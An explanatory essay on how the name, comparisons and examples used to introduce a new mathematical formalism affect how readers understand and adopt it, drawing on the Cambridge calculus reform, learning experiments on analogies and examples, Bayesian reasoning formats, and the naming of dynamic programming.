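# How framing a new formalism against an incumbent shapes its comprehension and adoption

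## What does it mean to frame a new formalism against an incumbent?

Mathematicians and scientists usually introduce a new framework by comparing it with one their readers already use, giving it a name that echoes or rejects the old one, and working through a few examples. These choices don't change the mathematics, but they may affect who understands the framework and who adopts it. The question has come up for Bayesian networks (which store probabilities on a graph), causal graphs in epidemiology and economics, category theory (a general language for mathematical structure), and new theories of rational decision. It has also come up in theoretical alignment, the mathematical study of what agents are and how to make an AI pursue intended goals, where authors and readers of two recent frameworks argued publicly about how to present them.

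### Dots and d's

Calculus is a much older case. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed it in the late seventeenth century, and each used his own notation. Newton treated quantities as flowing in time and put a dot over a letter to mark its rate of flow, or fluxion. Leibniz wrote dx and dy for very small differences in x and y. For the curve y = x², Newton's notation gives ẏ = 2xẋ and Leibniz's gives dy = 2x dx. Dividing the first equation by ẋ and the second by dx gives the same slope, ẏ/ẋ = dy/dx = 2x.

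Mathematicians of the period could move between fluxions and the differential calculus. The historian Niccolò Guicciardini argues that from about 1687 to 1740 British and continental authors easily read each other's work and converted Newton's dots into Leibniz's d's, according to a review published by the Mathematical Association of America. In 1815 the Encyclopaedia Britannica's entry *Fluxions* still presented the two as a single branch of analysis with a British name and a continental one. Some people still took sides. In Amory's 1756 novel *John Buncle*, a character explains that both methods reach the same conclusions but that fluxions are far superior.

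Some British mathematicians used the d's well before they became standard in Britain. Robert Woodhouse, a Cambridge mathematician, used them throughout a book in 1803, and the Scot James Ivory used them in a paper of 1809, probably without persuading their colleagues, according to the chapter *The Analytical Society* (2009). In 1811 a group of Cambridge undergraduates, including Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock, founded the Analytical Society to bring continental mathematics into the university. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Babbage recalled proposing that the Society's volume of papers advertise "pure D-ism in opposition to the Dot-age of the University", a pun on deism and dotage. He and Herschel published the papers under a tamer title, *Memoirs of the Analytical Society* (1813). Craik, in *Mathematical analysis and physical astronomy in Great Britain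 and Ireland, 1790-1831* (2016), writes that the volume had almost no effect and that the reformers had far more influence with two teaching books: an 1816 translation of an elementary calculus by the French author Sylvestre Lacroix, and a collection of examples in 1820.

The sharpest dispute was over the examinations. As an examiner in 1817, Peacock set questions in dy/dx and converted them into dots at the foot of the paper so that candidates trained on fluxions could read them. Becher (2004), in *Peacock, George*, reports such an outcry that Peacock feared official proceedings. William Whewell, who supported Peacock, blamed the questions. In a letter to Herschel, reproduced in MacTutor's *George Peacock*, he complained that Peacock had "stripped his analysis of its applications" when he should have set hard physical problems that people "could not do their own way". Peacock examined again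 in 1819, alongside another former member of the Society, and included a good deal of applied mathematics. From then on dy/dx was the norm at Cambridge.

### Terms

A *formalism* is a set of definitions, notation and rules for stating and solving a class of problems. The *incumbent* is the formalism that the intended audience already knows and uses for those problems. In Cambridge in 1811, for example, the incumbent was the calculus of fluxions. *Framing* is the choice of name, comparison and examples used to introduce a formalism, and it leaves the mathematics unchanged.

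Under these definitions, notation is part of the formalism, so switching from dots to d's changes more than the framing. In the Cambridge story, the framing is everything the reformers presented with the d's, and they varied it a good deal while keeping the d's the same.

*Comprehension* means being able to state a formalism, apply it and correctly identify its limits. It is distinct from approval. Babbage says he came to Cambridge able to work equally well in Newton's dots, Leibniz's d's and the dashes of the French mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, but he campaigned only for Leibniz's notation. *Adoption* is the use of a formalism by people other than its authors, as seen in papers, teaching, software or practice. People can adopt a formalism before they understand or approve of it, as when a Cambridge student after 1819 used dy/dx because the examiners did.

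The parts of framing can vary independently, and it helps to keep them apart when someone says that a framework was "badly presented".

The name is the easiest part of the framing to change, but perhaps the hardest to take back. Guicciardini (1989), in the conclusion to his history of the Newtonian calculus in Britain, notes that the old treatises on fluxions are still labelled "dotage". Yet Roger Cotes, Brook Taylor and Colin Maclaurin did original work with fluxions between 1700 and 1740, and Guicciardini dates the start of the British decline only to the 1740s.

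An author who compares a new formalism with an incumbent has to choose which version of the incumbent to use, as well as what to say about it. Craik reports that Woodhouse, who himself preferred Leibniz's d notation, raised this issue in his review of the Lacroix translation. Woodhouse objected to comparing fluxions as Newton first presented them with a differential calculus that mathematicians had been improving since Leibniz. A fair comparison would use the current version of both. The same objection applies whenever an author compares a new formalism with a textbook version of its rival.

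Examples divide roughly into toy examples and problems the audience already has. A *toy example* is a small problem invented to demonstrate the formalism. It is easy to follow, but a reader can still see no use for the formalism afterwards. Whewell wanted the second kind of example, problems that his colleagues recognised as theirs and found hard to solve with their own tools.

### Generalise, match, repair, replace

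Authors who compare a new formalism with an incumbent usually say the two are related in one of four ways. Each claim puts a different burden on a reader who knows the incumbent well.

A *generalisation claim* is the claim that the incumbent is a special case of the new formalism. Peacock made one in his *Treatise on Algebra* (1830), which treats arithmetic as a special case of algebra. In the arithmetic of positive numbers, the rule (a − b)(c − d) = ac − ad − bc + bd holds when a is larger than b and c is larger than d. Peacock dropped this restriction. Setting a and c to 0 and b and d to 1 then gives (−1)(−1) = 1, which could not be stated in the older arithmetic. To assess a generalisation claim, the reader has to find the restriction that recovers the incumbent, check that the new formalism gives the same answers under it, and look for a case that matters outside it. If there is no such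 case, the reader can fully accept the claim and keep using the incumbent.

Calling a new formalism "more general" can also hide what it loses. In essays of about 1821, Babbage tried to free algebra from number altogether by admitting only equations whose two sides reduce to the same symbols (Fisch, 1999, *The Making of Peacock's Treatise on Algebra*). The finite sum 1 + x + … + xⁿ = (1 − xⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − x) meets this condition, but the infinite series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) does not, so Babbage moved all such series out of pure analysis and into its application to numbers. Anyone who regularly used infinite series would need to know this before agreeing that the new system contained the old one.

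A different claim is that the two formalisms are equivalent, meaning that an explicit rule, a *translation*, turns statements of either one into statements of the other without changing what is true. The footnotes on Peacock's 1817 paper were a translation. A translation is often quick to check, but it also shows readers that the new formalism proves nothing new, and they may reasonably ask why anyone should bother with it. The answer has to be that it saves effort. Leonhard Euler argued in 1755 that a tenth fluxion needs ten dots over a letter, while d¹⁰y is legible at a glance. Woodhouse compared the notations in 1803 and granted that neither had much advantage in simple cases.

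An author may instead claim to repair a gap in the incumbent, such as a well-known one in the early calculus. To find the slope of y = x², one took a small step h, computed ((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h, and then dropped the h. The division requires that h is not zero, but dropping it treats h as zero. Limits avoid this contradiction because they require only that 2x + h comes as close to 2x as anyone likes when h is small enough. Guicciardini's *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe* describes how Jean d'Alembert, Lacroix and others on the continent took up limits, an idea they associated with Newton, and kept Leibniz's notation. A repair like this is easy to adopt because readers keep nearly all their existing methods. But they must first agree that there is a gap, and people often don't when their calculations keep giving correct results.

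Readers give up the most when a new formalism is framed as a replacement, because they have to abandon the incumbent's textbooks and stock problems and their own years of practice with it. At Cambridge, a good place in the mathematics examination almost guaranteed a college fellowship, so a change of symbols put careers at stake. Where there is no incumbent, readers have nothing to give up. Craik notes that the University of Dublin long taught no fluxions, then went straight from no calculus to the continental kind around 1812.

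Claims that a new formalism generalises the incumbent or is equivalent to it are mathematical and can be proved or refuted. A claim to repair the incumbent also involves a judgement about whether the gap matters. A claim to replace it is advice. Readers can easily confuse these claims. When an author proves that the new formalism contains the old one, readers can take this to mean that they should give up the old one. The proof doesn't establish that, and a reader who resents the advice may dispute a valid theorem.

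### Four pieces of mathematics

Most modern disputes of this kind, outside category theory, concern probability or choice, and a few definitions recur in them. A bag of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, will illustrate most of these definitions. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice.

A *random variable* is a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome of a chance process. For example, the number of heads in the two tosses is a random variable that assigns 1 to the outcome "heads, then tails".

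Two random variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third, Z, when P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z) for every value of Z that can occur. Once Z is known, learning X gives you no further information about Y. The two tosses are conditionally independent given the coin, but they are not independent outright. The chance of heads on the second toss is 3/4 before any toss and rises to 5/6 after heads on the first, because the first result is evidence about which coin came out of the bag.

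A *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) is a set of points connected by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Researchers use it to show which variables depend directly on which. For the bag, an arrow runs from the coin to each toss, and none runs between the tosses. The probability of a complete outcome is then the product of each variable's probability given the variables that point to it: P(coin, toss 1, toss 2) = P(coin) P(toss 1 | coin) P(toss 2 | coin).

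*Expected utility* is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, less than the 8 from carrying it, so an agent who maximises expected utility carries it. Rival decision theories disagree largely about how to read "if" in that definition.

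### What can count as evidence

Learning experiments come closest to isolating the effect of framing. An experimenter teaches two groups the same idea with different comparisons or examples, then tests both groups. These tests measure comprehension over an hour or a term, often among students with no stake in an incumbent. A professor deciding whether to rewrite a course is in a quite different situation. Citation data cover adoption, sometimes across thousands of papers, and statistical studies can relate it to factors such as who worked near whom. But citations give little indication of why people adopt a framework, and authors often cite frameworks they never use.

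Participants can report their motives, and letters from the time are a better source for this than memoirs. Whewell's letter is good evidence that one sympathetic reader in March 1817 thought Peacock had chosen the wrong examples. More than half a century later, Babbage remembered that his parody of a manifesto for the Society had declared Lacroix's book too perfect to need any comment. But the translation appeared with over a hundred pages of added notes, and Fisch traces the delay in publishing it to Peacock's insistence on them. Fisch takes the mismatch as a sign of a real disagreement among the reformers, which Babbage smooths over in his memoir.

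Researchers can also sometimes compare how one formalism reached two audiences, as the continental calculus reached Cambridge and Dublin. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the audiences always differ. Dublin had no incumbent, and it also differed from Cambridge in other ways.

Much of our knowledge of framing comes from case histories, which are weak evidence partly because they over-record successes. Lacroix counted eight symbols for the derivative in 1810. John Landen in London, Johann Pasquich in Budapest and Johann Philipp Grüson in Berlin had each devised one that nobody adopted, and case histories leave out how they presented them. If all three made the same choices as the Analytical Society, those choices explain little of the Society's success. The winners also tend to supply the record. Craik, following Guicciardini, points out that historians long credited the Society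 with bringing continental analysis to Britain largely because its former members said so, although many British and Irish mathematicians had read, reviewed and translated the French works before 1816.

Merit, people and timing also change along with the framing. Between 1817 and 1819 Peacock changed his examples, as Whewell had urged. He also gained a co-examiner who used the d's, whereas his colleagues in 1817 had kept to the traditional mathematics. The Lacroix translation had been in print for longer, and the war with France, which had made French books scarce and French ideas suspect, was further in the past. The d's were also better for some purposes. Nothing in the record separates the effects of these factors. Even the influence of the 1817 papers is disputed. Becher notes that historians almost universally credit them with starting the change, but Peacock himself concluded that they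 had accomplished nothing.

Case histories are better at refuting simple claims than at measuring how much the framing contributed, which requires another kind of evidence. For example, Cambridge in 1817 is a counterexample to the claim that a clear translation is enough to win acceptance.

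## Do comparisons and examples help people learn a new idea?

### Buddhism by way of Christianity

Around 1960 the American psychologist David Ausubel argued that a student's existing knowledge of a subject has more influence than anything else on how well the student learns something new in it. He proposed starting a lesson with an *advance organiser*, a short introduction, more general and abstract than the lesson, that gives students ideas to attach the details to. In an early test, two groups of undergraduates read 2,500 words on the metallurgy of carbon steel. Two days earlier, and again just before the passage, each group read a 500-word introduction, which covered general concepts for one group and history for the other. Three days later the group with the general concepts did better on a multiple-choice test. Matuschak, in *Ausubel*, a set of reading notes on the paper, puts the advantage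 at roughly half a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. A gain of half a standard deviation takes an average student past about 69% of the comparison group.)

In 1961 Ausubel and Donald Fitzgerald tested whether students learn new material better after reading a comparison with something they already know. Two days before studying a passage on Buddhism, undergraduates read one of three introductions: general concepts, the history of Buddhism, or a comparison with Christianity. The comparison, which Thomson reprints in *Amount of Study Time as a Factor in Meaningful and Rote Retention*, consists mostly of contrasts. Christians find salvation through Christ and by faith, for example, while Buddhists find it by their own effort and by reason. On a test three days after the passage, the students who had read the comparison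 did best, and those who had read the general concepts did no better than those who had read the history. After ten days, the comparison and general concepts groups both did better than the history group.

Students who knew more about Christianity also scored higher, even after allowing for verbal ability. But Ausubel and Fitzgerald (1961), in *Meaningful Learning and Retention*, report that the comparison helped when students knew too little about Christianity to keep the two religions apart. Similarly, in 1962 they found that an organiser for a passage on the hormones of puberty helped students of relatively low verbal ability. They suspected that the stronger students had organised the material for themselves. If so, a comparison may be least useful to the readers who know the incumbent best.

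The Buddhism result has not always been replicated. Thomson gave the original materials to 126 education students at the University of Victoria in Canada and analysed 114 of their scores. Those who read the comparison averaged 15.41 out of 45, and those who read the history averaged 15.11, a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. Study time had a much larger effect, with students averaging 16.6 after 45 minutes with the passage and 14.2 after 15 minutes. But an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Thomson's students also read the introduction and the passage in one sitting, and they learned little under any condition, since a dozen students who had read nothing averaged 9.8.

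Thomson also reports an objection by the psychologist Benton Underwood. A delayed test can't show whether an organiser improves learning or slows forgetting unless the experimenter also measures initial learning, because students who learn more at first will remember more later. This is a serious problem for Ausubel's theory of memory, but it matters less to an author who only wants readers to end up knowing more.

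A dissertation, *Thirty years after Ausubel*, pooled organiser studies from the 1980s and compared them with earlier ones. Over the thirty years, groups with an organiser outperformed 67% of the control participants, or about 0.44 standard deviations if the figure describes the average student. Preschool children and students with learning disabilities gained most consistently. The results grew more variable over time, so Thomson's failure to find an effect isn't especially surprising. Organisers probably help modestly on average.

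### Lining up two cases

In the 1980s, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed *structure mapping*, an account of how comparison works. The standard classroom analogy between an equation and a balance scale illustrates it.

A learner comparing an equation to a set of scales first aligns the two by pairing parts that play the same role. The equals sign goes with the pivot, and the expressions on either side go with the weights in the pans. These parts look different, but they match because they relate to each other in the same way. The learner can then apply a relation from the scales to the equation. Adding the same weight to both pans keeps the scales level, so adding 5 to both sides of x − 5 = 2 should keep the equation true, which gives x = 7.

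Alignment also exposes differences. The equation has a "minus 5" where the scales would have a weight, and no pan can hold a weight of minus 5. Learners who have paired the parts will notice this mismatch, which marks a limit of the analogy. Scales and equations differ in many other ways, but those differences, such as the scales being made of metal, have no counterpart on the other side and teach nothing about algebra. Once learners have aligned the cases, they can drop the details of both and keep the shared structure, which is easier to apply to a new problem.

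This account also predicts when a comparison will mislead. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, describe a task in which young children see a bicycle and a tricycle and look for another thing of the same kind. The two are similar in both function and appearance, but a child who aligns them by function will choose a skateboard, while one who aligns them by appearance, as circles joined by a metal frame, may choose a pair of glasses.

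Adults can make the same kind of mistake with mathematics. In eighteenth-century calculus, ẏ = 2xẋ and dy = 2x dx seem to match term by term, which suggests that Newton's ẏ means the same as Leibniz's dy. This does no harm when finding slopes. But if a falling stone has dropped y = 5t² metres after t seconds, ẏ is its speed, 10t metres per second, while dy = 10t dt is a tiny distance. ẏ actually corresponds to dy/dt. Readers can easily make this error when two formalisms look alike, and may not discover it until the first problem in which the difference matters.

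The remedy is to tell the reader which parts correspond. Alfieri and colleagues cite classroom research in which analogies needed such cues to work, and they warn that without them students may learn something other than what the teacher intended. A translation between two formalisms spells out all the correspondences, while saying only that the new formalism "generalises" the old one leaves readers to find them themselves.

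### What the comparison experiments found

Alfieri and colleagues pooled 336 tests from 57 experiments in which some learners compared cases and others learned in another way. Those who compared cases did better by an average of 0.60 standard deviations across experiments and 0.50 across tests. Part of this advantage came from weak alternatives, since some of the other groups had seen only one case or hadn't studied at all. In the fairest tests, both groups studied the same cases, and those who saw them side by side still did better than those who saw them one after the other, by 0.37 standard deviations.

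The gains were smaller in some of the conditions that matter most for a new formalism. The advantage was 0.22 on tests given on a later day, compared with 0.57 on immediate tests. It was 0.34 when learners had to adapt what they had learned and 0.52 when they could apply it directly. In mathematics it was 0.23, although the gap with other subjects closed in brief studies and among learners already familiar with the material.

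Jon Star and Bethany Rittle-Johnson, who study mathematics teaching, ran several of the classroom experiments. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) argues that comparing a new idea with a known one helps people recognise which features are important. Star and Rittle-Johnson's 2007 experiment with seventh-grade students compared the conventional way of solving an equation with a shortcut. The conventional way to solve 3(x + 1) = 15 is to multiply out, which gives 3x + 3 = 15 and then x = 4. The shortcut is to treat x + 1 as a single quantity and divide by 3, which gives x + 1 = 5 and reaches x = 4 sooner. Thirty-six students saw two such solutions together and explained why both worked and why one was preferable. Another 34 studied the solutions one at a time.

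The students already knew the conventional method, so this is close to what an author does when setting a new formalism beside an incumbent. Alfieri and colleagues calculate an average advantage of 0.25 for the students who compared, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.74. For a larger 2009 experiment by the same team, with 236 students, they calculate −0.10. On this evidence, comparing two methods for the same problem may help, but the benefit is probably small.

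The benefit of a comparison seems to depend on what learners look for. Those who looked only for similarities gained 0.68 standard deviations, and those who looked for both similarities and differences gained 0.28. Looking only for differences gave −0.19, but that figure comes from seven tests in a single experiment. Most of these learners were trying to extract one idea that two cases shared. Someone who already knows the incumbent has to learn where the new formalism departs from it, so these results don't justify playing down what is new. Ausubel and Fitzgerald's comparison consisted mostly of contrasts, and it helped learners at least once.

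The timing of the explanation made the largest difference. The advantage was 1.18 when learners compared cases before reading the general principle, 0.37 when they read the principle first, and 0.47 when they never read it. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that learners who have already read the principle may check each case against it instead of comparing the cases with each other. Comparing first may also prepare learners to understand the explanation.

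However, the figure of 1.18 comes from only seven experiments in three papers. The largest effects, between 1.46 and 1.77, all come from a 1998 paper by Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford. They had psychology students compare cases that showed patterns in human memory, then gave them the concepts that explained the patterns. Each of their three experiments had about 40 students. The 57 experiments were also not randomly assigned to different timings, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap. Still, papers on new formalisms usually put the general definition and the generalisation claim first and the examples later. An author could easily try working two familiar problems side by side before stating what they have in common.

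### Cups, flags and pizzas

The best-known dispute about examples concerns a small piece of algebra called a *group of order 3*. It is a set of three elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule works like addition on the numbers 0, 1 and 2, except that you subtract 3 from any sum of 3 or more, so 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. The 0 is the *identity*, which means that combining it with any element leaves that element unchanged.

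Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler taught this group to undergraduates in Ohio in an experiment published in *Science* in 2008. Eighteen students learned it as rules for combining a flag, a square and a circle. Twenty learned it with pictures of measuring cups that were one-third, two-thirds or completely full. The answer was the amount left over, so two cups at two-thirds leave one-third. Everyone then played what they were told was a children's game from another country. The game used new objects, such as a vase, and the experimenters explained that its rules had the same structure.

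The two groups had learned about equally well, averaging 80% with the symbols and 76% with the cups. In the new game, the students who had learned with symbols scored 76%, compared with 44% for those taught with cups, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) quotes Sloutsky saying the findings "cast doubt on a long-standing belief in education". In a passage that the British Psychological Society reproduced, the researchers concluded that traditional symbols may be more effective than "a series of 'good examples'".

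Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, objected that the symbols and the cups differed mathematically as well as in how concrete they were, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of concreteness. He also pointed out that the students only had to apply their knowledge to a very similar task and were prompted to do so.

In *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011) repeated part of the experiment in Belgium and added a new final task about pizzas cut into thirds. Students who had learned with symbols again did better on the original game, by 75% to 50%, but students who had learned with cups did better on the pizzas, by 84% to 73%. The original result had depended on a final task with arbitrary objects, which resembled the symbols more than the cups. An example seems to prepare people best for problems that resemble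 it.

Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, found a simpler problem with the cups. A full cup stood for 0, so students had to accept that combining two full cups leaves one full cup, and that one-third and two-thirds of a cup make a full cup even though they make 0 in the underlying arithmetic. In structure-mapping terms, the example led students to align "full" with the element that should be "empty". Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one and gave every version the same cover story, a children's game, in place of stories about detergent factories and archaeologists.

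With these changes, the gap in the game with arbitrary objects nearly disappeared. Among 76 Swiss undergraduates, those who had learned with symbols scored 78% and those who had learned with cups scored 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The cups group had learned the rules much better, scoring 95% against the symbols group's 70%. The cups group also scored higher, 78% against 70%, on a final test of whether students had grasped the general idea, which used the same kind of arithmetic with five numbers. That difference became significant only after the researchers removed outliers.

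Trninic and colleagues changed the cup and the stories together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they suspect the cup. They also used a slightly shorter test and kept students who had scored below chance, whom the earlier teams had removed. Even so, because the group of order 3 was the same throughout, this is unusually direct evidence that a detail of an example can matter. A badly chosen cup was probably at least part of the problem in the 2008 study, though that result alone might have suggested a problem with concrete examples in general.

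Any concrete example may be better than none. In *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts* (Micallef and Newton, 2022), paid online participants studied definitions from psychology, and those who also saw examples learned the concepts better. The best examples may depend on how much the reader already knows. In *Effects of Variation and Prior Knowledge on Abstract Concept Learning* (2015), participants learned a mathematical concept from examples that either looked alike or varied, and in one experiment the less knowledgeable participants did better with examples that looked alike.

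### Ten people out of two hundred

Many other studies keep the problem the same and vary how they present the numbers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) uses this example. In a certain population, 0.01% of people are addicted to heroin. Everyone who is addicted has fresh needle marks, and so do 0.19% of those who are not. How likely is a person with fresh needle marks to be addicted?

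Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

(1 × 0.0001) / (1 × 0.0001 + 0.0019 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.05

The alternative is *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people in an imagined population. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks. Of the other 99,990, about 190 also have needle marks. So 10 of the about 200 people with needle marks are addicted, which is again 5%.

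In a meta-analysis that Weber and colleagues cite, about 4% of participants solved problems of this kind when given probabilities, and about 24% did when given natural frequencies. Under the definitions used for the calculus, switching to frequencies is partly a change of notation as well as of framing. But Weber has shown that one can build the same mathematical structure with either, so one can translate between them. People can therefore be six times as likely to solve one version of a problem as the other, even if they would accept both as correct.

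Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some argue that human minds evolved to handle counts of events. Others think counts make it easier to see which group is part of which, such as the 10 addicts among the 200 people with needle marks. If the second explanation is right, any presentation that shows this relationship as clearly should work about as well.

Even with natural frequencies, three-quarters of people can't solve the problem. Weber and colleagues found that many of them turned the frequencies back into probabilities, then got lost in the harder calculation. German schools teach students to use probabilities, and Weber and colleagues compare this habit to a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most of them kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution, and many failed a problem that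 only the simple method could solve. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* (mental set) effect.

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. In a study of 160 gynaecologists described in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% correctly interpreted a positive mammogram from probabilities, and 87% did so after learning to translate probabilities into frequencies. The gynaecologists received training as well as a new format, so the format alone may not account for the whole improvement.

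But no presentation is best for every problem. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, point out that natural frequencies may be less suitable when a patient takes several tests in a row. Suppose a second, independent test has the same error rates as the needle marks. Of the 190 people wrongly flagged by the first test, the second would flag 0.36 of a person, so the reader has to start again with a larger imagined population to get whole numbers. With odds, the reader can continue from the first result. The odds of addiction after the first test are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, and a positive second test multiplies them by 1/0.0019, or about 526, which gives nearly 28 to 1. An author could therefore make either format look better than it is by using only single-test examples, which favor frequencies, or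 only sequences of tests, which favor odds.

### From students to researchers

In nearly all these experiments, the right answer was already known. Trninic and colleagues could call the full cup a bad example because mathematicians settled the properties of the group of order 3 long ago. Even a trial of teaching with new diagrams covered quantum theory, which physicists already accept. Someone proposing a new formalism, however, may be wrong about which of its parts correspond to the incumbent's, so expert readers have to check the comparison as well as learn from it. Readers could then easily learn the mistake from a vivid comparison.

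Researchers also know much more than most participants did, which probably weakens some of these effects but not others. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue that natural frequencies are an aid for novices, and that mathematically trained people can reason well from probabilities too. Part of their evidence on experts is their own work in preparation. If they are right, presentation should matter less to a mathematician reading a new definition than to a student. But Alfieri and colleagues found no reliable difference between beginners and experienced learners in how much comparison helped. Professional management consultants who compared negotiation cases gained 0.51 standard deviations, about as much as everyone else. However, those consultants were learning an established technique and had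 no reason to defend a rival one.

The Einstellung effect seems more likely to carry over to researchers, since psychologists have also found it in experts, and a researcher may have used the incumbent for decades. Such a reader can translate each statement of the new formalism into the old one, do the work there, and conclude that the new one only adds steps. A comparison with the incumbent is the most natural way to introduce a formalism, but it makes this easier by showing the reader how to translate. No experiment described here has measured this drawback among researchers.

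The effect of a good or bad introduction may also partly fade over time. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 laypeople medical problems in natural frequencies and tested them again 8 to 10 days later. Repeated exposure to such problems helped about as much as brief training with highlighted text or animations. Researchers who work with a formalism for months get far more exposure, so a poor introduction need not leave them confused for long. But researchers must choose to put in those months and can stop after the abstract, whereas the students in these experiments read the passage because an experimenter gave it to them.

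## What difference does a name make?

Readers usually see a formalism's name before any other part of its framing, often in a title, and many read no further. They can learn more from some kinds of names than from others.

Some new formalisms are named by modifying the incumbent's name, as with "non-Euclidean geometry." A reader who knows Euclid's geometry can infer from this name that at least one of Euclid's assumptions fails, and will probably expect the rest to hold. The same reader may also take the name as a rejection of Euclid. The name doesn't identify the assumption that fails, which is that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a given point outside it. A reader who doesn't know Euclid's geometry will get almost no information from the name.

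Other names describe only one part of a formalism. "Inverse probability", an older name for reasoning with Bayes' theorem, refers to the direction of the reasoning, from observed effects back to their causes. The hint is accurate and useful, but newcomers can mistake that part for the whole formalism.

An author may also take a word from a field that readers respect, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl did with "Bayesian network". Readers then expect the new formalism to meet that field's standards.

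Opaque names, such as "prospect theory" for an account of risky choice, raise few expectations. They rarely mislead, but readers need some other reason to look further. Opaque names have not kept statisticians from using the "jackknife" and the "bootstrap". *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006) traces the name "bootstrap" to Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a lake by his own bootstraps.

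Critics name formalisms too. A student who hears a lecturer call category theory "abstract nonsense" will expect it to be empty, unless they know that its users also use the phrase fondly.

### Hiding mathematics from Washington

In 1949 the mathematician Richard Bellman began to study multistage decision processes, in which each choice affects the options available later. He was working at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force paid for. Suppose a driver can pay a toll of 2 to reach town B or 4 to reach town C. The cheapest way home costs another 7 from B and another 3 from C. B looks better at first, but the totals are 2 + 7 = 9 through B and 4 + 3 = 7 through C. Bellman's method solves the last stage first and works backwards:

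V(s) = the minimum over choices a of [c(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the lowest total cost from position s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of choice a, and s′ is the position that a leads to.

In *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Dreyfus reprints the passage of Bellman's 1984 autobiography that explains the name *dynamic programming*. Bellman says he chose it in the autumn of 1950 to hide that he was doing mathematics from Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, who hated the word "research". He used "programming" instead of "planning", which he thought was a bad word for various reasons. "Dynamic" conveyed change over time and had a precise meaning in physics. He also believed nobody could use it as an insult, and he considered the full name "something not even a Congressman could object to".

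The dates don't fit this story, because Bellman had published a paper on dynamic programming in 1952 and Charles Wilson didn't become Secretary of Defense until January 1953. Bellman was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier and may have confused two periods. The control theorist Harold Kushner remembered Bellman telling him instead that he added "dynamic" to upstage George Dantzig's linear programming. Both motives could be genuine. But Bellman also says that Ed Paxson, a RAND colleague, suggested he work on "multistage decision processes", so the plainer name was evidently acceptable inside RAND.

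If the story is accurate, Bellman chose the name to satisfy a sponsor, not to help readers. Neither "dynamic" nor "programming" suggests working backwards from the last stage. His account also gives a good reason to adopt the method under any name. The incumbent method for control problems was the calculus of variations, and he found that a small change in a problem could require an entirely new solution. Dynamic programming offered a general way to get numerical answers, just as digital computers were becoming available.

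### From inverse probability to Bayesian

Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability for each hypothesis, called a *prior*. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who developed the method in the 1770s, gave all possibilities the same prior when he had no reason to favour any. For a coin of unknown bias, this means that after h heads in n tosses, the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads in three tosses, that chance is 4/5. Nineteenth-century critics such as George Boole and John Venn objected to the equal priors, but the method, known as inverse probability, remained the usual one until the 1920s and 1930s, when Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed alternatives that didn't use priors.

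Fienberg finds the earliest printed uses of "Bayesian" as a label for probabilities in notes that Fisher wrote for a 1950 collection of his own papers. Fisher was separating his own approach from one he rejected, and Fienberg calls his remark derisory. Supporters of the rejected approach soon took up the word. Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which gave the movement its foundations, never used it and mentioned Bayes only in connection with his theorem, but by 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer were using it throughout their textbook on decision theory.

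Fienberg says Fisher's remark can't explain why statisticians adopted the word or the methods. He points instead to new work on decisions and subjective probability, the groups around Savage in Chicago and around Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard, and the founding of separate statistics departments. The word may have arisen without Fisher. Dennis Lindley, one of the early Bayesians, noted that Abraham Wald had already called certain decision rules "Bayes solutions", which is a short step from "Bayesian".

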